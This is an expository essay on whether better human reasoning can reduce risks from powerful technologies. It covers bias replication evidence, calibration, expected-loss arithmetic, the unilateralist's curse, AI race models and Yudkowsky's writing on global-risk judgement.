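# Human rationality as a safeguard when people shape increasingly powerful technologies

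## The claim and the terms it depends on

Psychologists and philosophers use "rationality" here to mean forming beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. Since the 1970s, researchers have catalogued how people fall short of both, and some have tried to teach people to do better. Writers on technological risk see better reasoning as a safeguard, because people can now build things whose effects reach far beyond their makers, such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced AI systems, and a misjudgement by those in charge could harm many others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, set out an early version of this argument in a 2008 book chapter. It remains influential in the rationalist community, a network of writers and groups around the website LessWrong that studies and practises better reasoning.

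The argument rests on three claims: greater technological power makes errors more harmful, a substantial share of those errors comes from bias rather than ignorance or bad incentives, and people can reduce bias by enough to matter. Each claim needs its own test, because someone can accept one and reject another. One critic might accept the first claim but think that most disasters come from companies pursuing profit, in which case liability law would do more good than lessons in reasoning. Another might agree that bias is widespread but doubt that teaching removes it.

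The claim about causes is the hardest to pin down. Suppose an engineer approves a faulty valve. If the test results never reached her, the cause was ignorance. If she saw them but signed because a delay would have cost her a bonus, the cause was bad incentives. If she had already decided that the valve was sound, and so read an ambiguous result as a pass, the cause was bias. In each case, an outsider sees only her signature on a form. The causes can also combine, since the bonus gives her a reason to read an ambiguous result as a pass.

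The size of the effect also matters. To use invented figures, if bias causes 30% of the serious errors in a field and a course prevents a fifth of those, serious errors fall by 6%. That reduction would be very valuable for a technology that could kill millions, but for office scheduling it might not repay the cost of the course.

### Rationality and bias

Epistemic rationality is the skill of fitting beliefs to evidence. A person uses it when they look at the sky, check the forecast and conclude that rain is likely. Instrumental rationality is the skill of choosing acts that serve one's goals. The same person uses it when they take an umbrella because they want to stay dry. A person can use one skill without the other, for example by expecting rain but leaving the umbrella at home out of habit.

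A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency in judgement that departs from a stated standard of good reasoning. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) lists facts, rational behaviour, statistics and logic as such standards. A bias is systematic in that it pushes people's judgements in the same direction, whereas random errors fall on both sides of the truth and partly cancel when many judgements are averaged. For example, replacing a car that does 16 miles per gallon with one that does 20 looks like a smaller gain than going from 34 to 50, but over 10,000 miles the first change saves 125 gallons and the second about 94. Arithmetic is the standard in this case. Forecasts about new technology often have no such standard at the time, so it is difficult to show that a judgement was biased and not merely different from someone else's.

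Three biases recur throughout the literature on risk:

- Confirmation bias means seeking, reading or weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes. A buyer who has settled on a particular car studies the good reviews and puts the bad ones down to careless owners.
- Anchoring means letting an initial number or idea pull a later judgement towards it. The asking price of a second-hand bicycle affects what a buyer thinks it is worth, even if the seller made the price up.
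- Overconfidence means holding judgements with more certainty than their accuracy warrants. Someone who is "certain" of having turned the oven off, and is wrong one time in five, is overconfident.

In *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, Prims and Moore divide overconfidence further. Overestimation is thinking one performed better than one did, overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, and overprecision is being too sure one knows the truth. Overprecision probably matters most for dangerous technology, because a team that allows for too narrow a range of outcomes will prepare for too few of them.

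### Calibration and the Brier score

To measure overprecision, researchers need people to put numbers on their beliefs. Calibration is how closely the probabilities people assign to statements match how often those statements are true. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time.

The Brier score of a set of such forecasts is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the statement proves true and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

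Suppose a person makes many statements, gives each a probability of 90%, and is right 60% of the time. Each true statement scores (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each false one scores (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The average is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If the person had said 60% each time, the average would have been 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Someone with no knowledge might say 50% every time, which scores 0.25. The overconfident person does worse than that, despite being right more often than not.

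When a person gives every statement the same probability *p*, and a fraction *f* of the statements prove true, the score splits into two parts:

Brier score = (*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*)

In the example, the first part, the penalty for poor calibration, is 0.09, and the second is 0.24. Better calibration can remove only the 0.09. To score below 0.24, the person would have to tell the true statements from the false ones and give them different probabilities, which takes knowledge of the subject. The score therefore separates, at least roughly, error that debiasing might reduce from error that takes more information to reduce.

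### Which biases have held up

Psychologists usually report the size of an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 15 points, and one group averages 106 and the other 100, d is 6/15, or 0.4. By convention, 0.2 counts as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means that the average member of the higher group scores higher than about 69% of the lower group. Cohen's d does not show whether the thing measured has any practical importance.

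Effects in psychology often shrink when other laboratories repeat the experiments. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated the studies behind 28 published findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 produced a statistically significant effect in the original direction, and the median effect size (Cohen's d) fell from 0.60 to 0.15. A bias described in a popular book may therefore be much weaker than it appears there, or absent.

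Anchoring has replicated far better than most effects. *Investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) reports results for four anchoring questions in 36 samples totalling 6,344 people. Before guessing a quantity, such as the height of Mount Everest, participants saw a number that was far too low or far too high. For the population of Chicago, the average guess was about 1 million among people given the low number and about 3 million among those given the high one. The effect was significant in every sample for all four questions, with effect sizes (d) between 1.17 and 2.42. The original experiment had a d of 0.93, but its design was different, so the apparent increase means little. The researchers presented the anchors as true limits (Chicago has more than 200,000 people, or fewer than 5 million), so part of the shift may have been a sensible use of a hint.

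*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, pools 2,601 effect sizes and finds an average of 0.825 in Hedges' g, a measure similar to d. The average stays large after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. But results vary a great deal between experiments, and the effect is weaker or absent when the anchor is a random number or when people have an incentive to be accurate.

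Numbers that merely appear in the surroundings don't seem to anchor people's estimates. FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failures to reproduce that effect. In one, part of the 2018 project, the effect size was d = 0.04, compared with 0.30 in the original study. The other, described in FORRT's *Seemingly incidental anchoring*, found ordinary anchoring but no effect from incidental numbers, and the researchers suggested that people have to think about a number explicitly before it influences them. The effect of anchors below the threshold of awareness also failed to replicate in two large attempts, according to FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring*. An opening estimate in a planning meeting could therefore plausibly act as an anchor, but a number on a poster in the room probably wouldn't.

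Two related biases also replicated in the 2014 project, with smaller effects than anchoring. Gain and loss framing is the tendency to prefer a safe option when a choice mentions lives saved, and a gamble when the same choice mentions deaths. This effect had a d of 0.60, about half the original figure. The sunk cost effect, in which people persist with something because they have already paid for it, had a d of 0.27, slightly above the original 0.23. Klein and colleagues tested it by comparing people's willingness to sit through a football match in freezing weather with a ticket they had bought and with a free one. Only half of the samples showed a significant difference.

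The best evidence of overconfidence comes from people who receive regular feedback and should have learned from it. *Learning to be overprecise* (2024) uses over 40,000 forecasts, each given as a range, from 20 years of a survey of finance professionals. The ranges were too narrow throughout. Individuals widened them after a miss and narrowed them after a hit, as they should, but not by enough to become calibrated. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* reports a preregistered study and its replication, with 3,388 tournament chess players from 22 countries. On average, they put their ability 89 points above their Elo rating, which measures a player's strength from results. A player with an 89-point advantage over an opponent would expect to score about five points in eight games, instead of the four expected between equals.

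*The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a post on LessWrong, disputes that such results show irrationality, partly because people's answers depend on how the question is asked. When researchers asked for ranges that people were 80% sure of, the ranges contained the true value 39% of the time. When they asked for the lower and upper limits separately, the figure rose to 57%. The post also defends narrow ranges as useful. For example, a dinner guest who says "5:30ish" tells the host more than one who says "between 5 and 8". A reader replied that nobody needs 90% ranges at dinner, and that researchers ask people to widen their ranges only when the question calls for a range like that. The reply is a strong one when someone has asked for a definite level of confidence, as a safety review might. Still, some of the measured overconfidence comes from the form of the question, since the shortfall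 from 80% nearly halved when the question changed.

Confirmation bias is less well established than its fame suggests. It was not among the 13 effects in the 2014 project, and it has no single standard test, because the term covers both how people search for evidence and how they judge it. The well-supported part is that people rate a study more highly when its result suits them. Still, in experiments that randomly assign which evidence people read, people on both sides of an issue have tended to shift their beliefs towards that evidence.

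### Changing the incentives, the procedure or the person

Morewedge and colleagues distinguish three ways to improve decisions. One is to change incentives so that good choices are better rewarded. A school canteen that halves the price of fruit will sell more of it. But incentives can backfire. When Israeli daycare centres introduced a small fine for late pickups, more parents arrived late, because the fine made lateness something they could buy. Incentives also do little for people who want to be right but do not know how. Larrick (2004) argues in *Debiasing* that money and accountability mainly help people who already have the skills to do better.

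Changing the procedure or setting leaves the person and the rewards as they are. A decision procedure is a rule or routine, such as a checklist or outside review, that shapes a decision no matter who makes it. The setting includes how a choice appears on the page. The fuel puzzle becomes much easier if car labels give gallons per 100 miles, because a buyer can then subtract one figure from the other. No one has to learn about bias for this to work. But such changes tend to fix one kind of decision at a time, and somebody must foresee that decision and design for it.

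Debiasing training means teaching people to notice and correct biases in their own judgement, usually through some mix of explanation, practice and feedback. It is attractive for new technology because a trained person can use the skill in situations for which nobody has written a checklist. That benefit depends on transfer, which is the use of a trained skill on problems or in settings unlike those of the training, and on retention, which is how long the effect lasts.

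Weather forecasters are well calibrated about rain but overconfident about general knowledge, so their skill transfers poorly. Morewedge and colleagues say one reason is that people often fail to recognise when an unfamiliar problem has the same structure as one they have practised. They add that expertise depends on clear feedback and on how often the outcome occurs. Forecasters learn within a day whether it rained, but the people who run a powerful new technology may wait years to learn whether a judgement was sound, and the outcome that matters most may never have happened before.

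### What each kind of evidence can show

A theoretical argument or model can support the claim about stakes by showing that, under given assumptions, the same mistake does more damage as the technology grows more powerful. It cannot establish how many mistakes come from bias or whether a course would prevent them.

Case reports, such as accident inquiries, mainly provide evidence about causes. A good inquiry can trace a mistaken belief from meeting to meeting and show what it led to, which also gives some idea of the stakes. It cannot establish how common such errors are, because investigators start from disasters and seldom examine similar decisions that turned out well. They also know the outcome, so warning signs look clearer to them than they did at the time.

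Surveys record what experts believe and how much they disagree. Once events have settled a question, surveys can also show that experts were poorly calibrated, which is evidence of bias, though a wrong forecast may equally reflect ignorance. Correlational studies examine whether people who score higher on reasoning tests also have better outcomes. Such a correlation gives some support to the claims about causes and remedies, but intelligence, education or money could produce both the high scores and the good outcomes, and statistical adjustment accounts only for factors that the researchers measured.

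Experiments give the strongest evidence on remedies. When researchers decide at random who receives training, a later difference between the groups is hard to explain except by the training or by chance. But no one can randomly assign training to the managers of many reactors and compare how many meltdowns follow, so experiments nearly always measure test scores, answers to classroom cases or decisions of modest importance. Whether the same training would improve a decision that could kill people depends on how well it transfers and how long its effects last.

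## Why the same error costs more as technology grows more powerful

The claim about stakes is mostly arithmetic. When people make decisions about a technology, the loss they should expect from their mistakes is the product of four quantities:

Expected loss = number of decisions × chance of error × chance that an error goes uncaught × harm from an uncaught error

Suppose managers at a chemical plant make 1,000 safety decisions a year and get 2% of them wrong, and inspectors miss one error in ten. Of the 20 errors a year, two go uncaught. If each does $50,000 of damage, the expected loss is $100,000 a year. The company then builds a larger plant, where an uncaught error does $5 million of damage. The managers are as careful as before, but the expected loss is now $10 million a year. Unless the inspectors catch more errors, the managers would have to cut their error rate from 2% to 0.02% to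 bring the loss back to $100,000.

The managers and inspectors could also both contribute to the reduction. If the managers made a tenth as many errors and the inspectors missed a tenth as large a share of them, the expected loss would fall by the same factor of a hundred. Better reasoning therefore does not have to supply the whole reduction, and it probably couldn't. A course that prevented a fifth of the managers' errors would save $20,000 a year at the old plant and $2 million at the new one, but it would still leave the new plant with an expected loss of $8 million. As the harm from an error grows, the same course becomes more valuable but falls further short of what is needed.

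Aviation regulators use similar logic. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliners under a rule that requires an "inverse relationship" between the probability of a failure and its severity (FAA *AC 25.1309-1A*, 1988). A reading light may fail fairly often, but the flight controls must almost never fail.

The formula treats a one in a million chance of a million deaths as equal to one certain death. Some people think the gamble is worse, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper on very unlikely catastrophes, that for them the expected loss is a minimum measure of how bad it is. The example also assumes that people do not become better decision-makers just because their tools become more powerful. In *A fault in our design*, Dickey quotes the engineering writer Henry Petroski, who argued that designers today can make the same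 cognitive mistakes as designers 3,000 years ago.

Dickey also describes the *Charles Mallory*, a fast new ship that sailed from San Francisco to Honolulu in 13 days in 1853 with smallpox on board. On slower ships, outbreaks had ended before the ships reached Hawaii. By his account, the epidemic that followed killed a fifth of Hawaii's population. The same mistake, letting an infected person board, would have done much less harm on a slower ship.

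### Mistakes that cannot be undone

People usually make fewer errors over time by fixing what went wrong after each failure. If a faulty door latch brings down an aircraft, engineers redesign the latch, and the fault causes one crash instead of dozens. This works only if enough survives the failure for people to apply what they learned. When the harm is irreversible and very large, most of the loss comes with the first failure, so people have to get the decision right beforehand.

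A clean record can mislead the operators of a powerful technology. Suppose the technology has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster. It has a 61% chance of running for 50 years without one, and by then its operators may well think it safe. But over 100 years, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%.

If the disaster would kill everyone, a clean record is even weaker evidence, because anyone alive to examine it will find that no disaster has happened. Ord and colleagues report that physicists overlooked this in the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The machine had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed the omission. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still less than one in a trillion per year.

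Trial and error remains useful where small failures have the same causes as large ones. Ord and colleagues suggest that if a risk estimate also predicts how often minor accidents should happen, analysts can check that prediction against the accident record. But some disasters have no minor version, and then people have to rely on calculation.

### When the risk analysis is wrong

Suppose that experts put the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this figure holds only if the experts' argument is sound. Let X stand for the disaster, A for a sound argument and ¬A for a flawed one. If the disaster happens, the argument was either sound or flawed, so the two cases add up to the total:

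P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and ¬A)

The probability of two things both being true is the probability of one, multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. The formula therefore becomes:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

Here P(X | A) is the probability of the disaster if the argument is sound, and it is the only quantity in the formula that the experts have estimated. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The first term is then just under one in a billion, and the second is one in a million. The total is about one in a million, roughly a thousand times the experts' figure.

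One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail because of its background theory, its model of the particular case or its calculations. The 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test exposed a faulty model, which had left out an important reaction. One safety analysis for the Brookhaven collider needed about 30 steps to reach an upper limit on the risk of two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a flaw in the whole argument would be 0.3%.

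Only some of these flaws come from bias. Mixing up metric and imperial units, for example, is a simple mistake. Bias is more likely when analysts choose among several imperfect models, because they may favour the one that gives the answer they want. Ord and colleagues expect a project's advocates to lean towards judging it safe and its opponents towards judging it dangerous.

The weak point of the formula is P(X | ¬A), which nobody knows how to measure. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and if the chance of disaster is one in a billion even when the argument fails, the total stays at about one in a billion. The formula is more useful for working out what someone must believe to call a risk acceptable. Ord and colleagues did this for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it, a disaster would kill 6.5 billion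 people, and the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody should assume a figure that low without further argument. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a physicist who spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the collider, a figure so small that almost any doubt about the argument matters more than the figure itself.

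This reasoning does not rule out every action that can't be proved safe. No one can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless, but Ord and colleagues argue that, without a plausible way for it to cause disaster, dropping the pencil is no more likely to destroy the world than holding on to it, so the two risks cancel. Analysts can also reduce the doubt by adding a second, independent argument. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the second term in the example falls from one in a million to one in a billion.

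### When anyone can act alone

Danger also depends on how many people can make the decision. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia for hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use the case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse, in which the person who most overrates an act decides for everyone because any member of the group can act without the others.

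Suppose that *n* people consider an act that would in fact do harm. Each has a probability *p* of wrongly judging it worthwhile, and their errors are independent. Each person refrains with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one acts is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If ten people each have a 5% error rate, at least one of them acts about 40% of the time. Halving the error rate to 2.5% lowers this to about 22%, but doubling the group to twenty people brings it back to about 40%. Technology may well increase the number of people able to act. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) expects deeper scientific understanding to give individuals and small groups ever more power to affect the world.

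Random errors are enough to cause the curse, even when no one is selfish or biased. Bostrom and colleagues consider people who each estimate an act's value with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each person has a 16% chance of thinking it positive, and with four people the chance that someone acts is about 50%. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that optimism makes this worse. If all four also overrate the act by 0.5, the chance rises to about 77%. Training that removed all of their optimism would only bring it back to about 50%.

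Before acting, a person can ask what it would mean if everyone else had considered the same act and declined. Sensible bidders at an auction reason similarly when they bid less than their own estimate, because the winner is likely to be whoever overestimated most. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if good and bad acts are equally common, a person should act only if they put the value above 0.54 when two people are able to act, or above 1 when four are. They doubt that many people could do this calculation, so they also propose simpler norms, such as a majority vote among those able to act. With ten voters and independent 5% error rates, a majority would wrongly approve a harmful act about three times in a million.

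These figures cover only harmful acts, but restraint also prevents good ones. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, names people such as Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman, who did great good by defying those around them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better on balance if everyone had conformed. Some commenters reply that the past is a poor guide because newer technology has more global and less reversible effects. Their argument supports caution about releasing an engineered organism, but not about publishing an unpopular theory.

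### When people make the same mistakes

If the ten people always erred together, the chance that someone acts would fall from 40% to 5%, the same as for one person. Correlated errors therefore weaken the curse, but they make the vote much less reliable. The chance that it approves the harmful act would rise from about three in a million to 5%. If half of each person's errors came from a misjudgement that affects all ten at once, someone would act about 25% of the time, and the vote would approve the harmful act about 2.5% of the time.

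The same problem affects the inspectors in the expected-loss formula. Three inspectors who each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a thousand if they err independently, but one in ten if they all miss the same errors. The FAA's current aviation guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, treats several failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent.

A second reader will often catch a random slip, but one who shares the first reader's bias may make the same mistake, and adding a third may not help. Removing a shared bias would therefore improve both the individual judgements and the checks on them, which may be the best reason to care about bias in particular. However, a course that taught everyone the same faulty method could have the opposite effect.

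AI systems could become another source of shared error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes how forecasters who all consult the same three to five AI models might share the models' mistakes, leaving a large crowd with only a handful of independent opinions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the chance agreement expected from their accuracy. Using one model to check another may therefore catch fewer errors than people expect.

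### Whether safeguards keep up

The chemical plant's expected loss rose a hundredfold because the harm grew and nothing else changed. In practice, people often add protection as the danger grows. The FAA tells aircraft designers to assume that any single part may fail on any flight, however unlikely, and to make sure no such failure is catastrophic. Designers do this with backup systems, separation between components and margins for unforeseen conditions. Feedback can also improve. Dickey notes that the bridge built in Minneapolis after the 2007 collapse has 323 sensors, which send engineers live data on stress, corrosion and movement.

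Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* that society can tolerate many individual errors if its institutions have good ways of catching them, so "perfect individual rationality may not be needed". For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects should nearly always pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such problems.

But Armstrong thinks this protection is weak against rare disasters, in poorly regulated fields and for new technologies. Institutions adapt mainly to problems they have already faced. When critics challenged researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them, the researchers relied on internal reviews and reviewers with similar priorities. Those checks suited ordinary research, but nobody had designed them for the risk of a pandemic. In the 1920s, governments had no effective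 way to regulate pollution, so the makers of leaded petrol faced little outside control.

Someone also has to decide which failures a safeguard should cover, and that person can be overconfident too. The objection is therefore strong for airliners, where regulators have decades of accidents to learn from, and much weaker for a technology whose first serious accident could be its worst.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how the harm from a mistake grows as AI systems act more independently, while more capable systems should make fewer mistakes. Whether the expected harm rises or falls depends on whether the harm per mistake grows faster than the number of mistakes shrinks. The paper also recommends releasing systems in stages and checking their actions before they take effect.

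### Clearer thinking and dangerous work

Better reasoning might also raise the other terms in the formula. Researchers who judge evidence well abandon dead ends sooner and choose more promising experiments, so they may build a dangerous technology earlier. If a reasoning course halves people's error rate but also doubles the number of hazardous projects they can carry out, the expected loss stays the same, and it rises if the projects also become more powerful.

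Nielsen makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that a deeper understanding of the world gives people more power both to improve and to damage it. He warns that technologies for increasing human intelligence could create new risks of misuse. He quotes a 1955 essay in which the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that "useful and harmful techniques lie everywhere so close together" that no one can separate them.

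Von Neumann nevertheless put his hope in good day-to-day judgement and in "patience, flexibility, intelligence". If people will keep making such decisions anyway, worse reasoning is hardly a safeguard. Knowing how far to trust a forecast helps a safety reviewer at least as much as an engineer, so training regulators and reviewers to reason better should speed up dangerous work less than training development teams. But this only partly answers the objection, because no one can keep general lessons in reasoning from the people who build things, and they may learn from a more accurate forecast that a dangerous project is feasible.

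### Why rational competitors may still race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI that can end in disaster even when every team reasons correctly. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

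Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team might have won anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

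*s* = µ/(*en*), and a chance of disaster of 1 − µ/(*en*)

This holds when µ is less than *en*. Otherwise, the teams take full precautions. When µ and *e* both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

Better self-knowledge can make the outcome worse. If each of the two teams learns its own capability but not its rival's, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Debiasing training often aims at this kind of accurate self-assessment, so in this race successful training could increase the danger.

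The model is very simple, with a single race, equal enmity between teams and no regulator, so its percentages are not forecasts. But it shows that good reasoning is not enough when teams are rewarded for haste. Changing the rewards works better. In the version where teams know nothing about capability, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50% to zero for two teams and from 80% to 60% for five. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

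Biased beliefs can still make a race worse, because real teams act on the dangers and rivalries they perceive. In a newer model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the people most worried about a catastrophe have the strongest reason to race if they think their rival is less careful than they are. If two rivals each believe this about the other, at least one of them is wrong and guilty of overplacement. Teams may also overrate the prize. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that making AI systems follow their developers' intentions would remove only one of several independent risks, so the winner of a race could still face a catastrophe through misuse or a gradual loss of human control. More accurate beliefs would weaken both motives for racing, but if one rival really is more reckless, accurate beliefs would also confirm the other's reason to hurry.

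## The idea in rationalist and AI safety writing

The worry that people gain power faster than good judgement is older than research on cognitive bias. The philosopher Bertrand Russell warned in *The Impact of Science on Society* (1952) that more knowledge would bring more sorrow unless people also grew wiser. In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that humanity had become powerful without becoming equally wise. Wisdom in this sense includes both what people want and how well they reason, and nobody has a good test for it. Rationalist writers focused on errors in judgement, the part of the problem that psychologists had studied in experiments.

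### Extinction by mistake

Yudkowsky (2006) begins *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* by arguing that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, because even greedy companies and reckless scientists need a world in which to enjoy their profits or careers. He concludes that if people do destroy it, they will probably do so by mistake. He drafted the chapter for a 2008 book on global catastrophes, and most of it applies published experiments on bias to the experts who would have to judge such risks.

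Ignorance or a race between rivals could also lead to a disaster that nobody wanted, so the argument about motives does not by itself show that bias is a large part of the danger. Yudkowsky relies on the experiments to establish that.

He also argues that fear of the consequences won't correct people's reasoning. In many experiments, paying people to be accurate did not remove their biases, even when researchers in China offered the equivalent of three months' salary. He thinks this is because people don't make mistakes on purpose, so they still don't know how to do better when the reward or danger is greater. The evidence is more mixed than he suggests, since incentives seem to weaken anchoring.

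Yudkowsky recommends a curriculum on bias for everyone who studies existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or something comparable. He wants at least one physicist on any committee about a possible physics disaster to know this research, and he doubts that a psychologist who can't read the equations could do the job instead. He uses himself as an example of someone who needed the lesson. He had once put a 90% chance on AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, most likely around 2018, but by 2006 he considered the claim "complete gibberish".

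### Three biases in the judgement of global risk

Availability is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In Yudkowsky's main example, people on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams and levees stop the smaller floods, so residents take fewer precautions, and the remaining floods do so much more damage that the yearly average rises. No one remembers a human extinction, so he expects people to underestimate the chance of one. The published chapter adds a possible near miss from long before writing, the eruption of Toba around 73,000 BCE, which may have left only a few thousand people alive.

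Availability can also exaggerate a danger. In an early study, people thought homicide killed more people than diabetes, and a follow-up found that such errors closely matched how often newspapers reported each kind of death. A disaster that appears in many films might also seem more probable than it is. A person who knows about the bias still has to work out which examples are affecting their judgement before they can tell which way to correct it.

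The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In the early 1980s, researchers asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked a second group how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an extra condition can never make an event more likely.

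Yudkowsky worries about detailed reassurances that a technology is safe, such as one that depends on five separate facts all being true. If each fact independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. People also underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. For seven independent events with a 10% chance each, that probability is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. Yudkowsky puts human extinction in this category because it could have many different causes. But any one path to extinction may require a long series of events, so by the conjunction rule, detailed stories of how it would happen are also less likely to be true.

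To illustrate overconfidence, Yudkowsky imagines an explosive called Substance P, which could wreck the planet if a strong enough radio signal reached it. The expert who discovered it estimates the threshold at about 4,000 terawatts. When a caller asks for limits, the expert is 99% sure the threshold is above 500 terawatts, 99% sure it is below 80,000, and rules out 10. Yudkowsky objects to asking for the best guess first, because the expert may anchor on it and set the limits too close to it. He also distrusts the extreme probabilities, which people tend to judge badly. A major study of nuclear reactor safety questioned its experts in the same way in 1975.

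In one experiment he cites, people answered general-knowledge questions with ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value. About 20 of the 1,000 ranges should have missed, but 426 did. Experts have done badly too. Seven leading engineers each estimated the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail, and gave a range with a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the ranges contained it. If each had an independent 50% chance of being right, all seven would miss less than 1% of the time. But the engineers were judging the same embankment, probably with similar methods, so the result is closer to one miss than to seven.

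Training helped somewhat. Before it, the true value fell outside people's 98% ranges 34% of the time, compared with the 2% expected of a well-calibrated group. After researchers explained calibration at length and gave people feedback on their answers, the miss rate on new questions of the same kind was 19%, so the training eliminated about half of the excess misses.

Yudkowsky's rough rule is that when an expert puts the odds against a disaster at a million to one without accident statistics or a well-tested model, the odds should be treated as more like twenty to one. Taken literally, the rule would imply about a 5% chance of disaster whenever an expert dismissed one out of hand, even if the supposed danger was dropping a pencil, which is absurd. It works better as a reason to ask what the expert's figure is based on.

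### Using knowledge of bias against other people

Someone who has learned a list of biases can use it to dismiss any argument they dislike. Yudkowsky attributes this to disconfirmation bias, the tendency to examine unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence. He cites a study in which Taber and Lodge gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action. The students worked harder to attack the arguments they disagreed with, and this tendency was strongest among those who knew the most about politics. Yudkowsky concludes that people who look for flaws only in their opponents' arguments become slower to change their minds with each new kind of flaw they learn to spot.

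Taber and Lodge also found that a balanced set of arguments pushed people further apart. That result fits poorly with the randomised experiments in which both sides tended to shift towards the evidence. But selective criticism is a risk even if balanced arguments don't push people apart, because people can judge arguments unfairly and still move a little in the right direction.

Yudkowsky returned to the problem in a 2007 essay, "Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People". He describes telling his mother that experts are overconfident, then hurriedly adding that she should be just as sceptical of her own opinions. She replied that she was going to use the idea all the time. To reduce this danger, he tries to warn people about confirmation bias before discussing calibration research with them, and the chapter follows that order.

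His other precaution is to put facts before psychology. He argues that anyone who thinks an opponent is biased should first show what the opponent got wrong, and that if there is no factual error, the bias hardly matters. A critic can call a novel about an asteroid strike hysterical, but estimating how often asteroids hit the Earth takes astronomy. This advice is harder to follow with forecasts about new technology, where each side may have little to examine except the other's reasoning.

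Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog for refining the art of human rationality. In *Rifts in Rationality*, a review of Yudkowsky's collected essays, Miller writes that Yudkowsky wrote most of them because he thought humanity faced a serious threat from AI and was not yet rational enough to see it. Miller, an economist who has given money to Yudkowsky's research institute, thinks much of the material could probably improve people's general thinking. He knows of no evidence that schools and universities teach broadly transferable thinking skills beyond the basics taught in elementary school.

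The motive behind the essays can bias judgments of whether their lessons worked. People who teach rationality in the hope that their students will come to see AI as a threat may take agreement as a sign of success, and see a student who reasoned well but reached the opposite conclusion as a failure.

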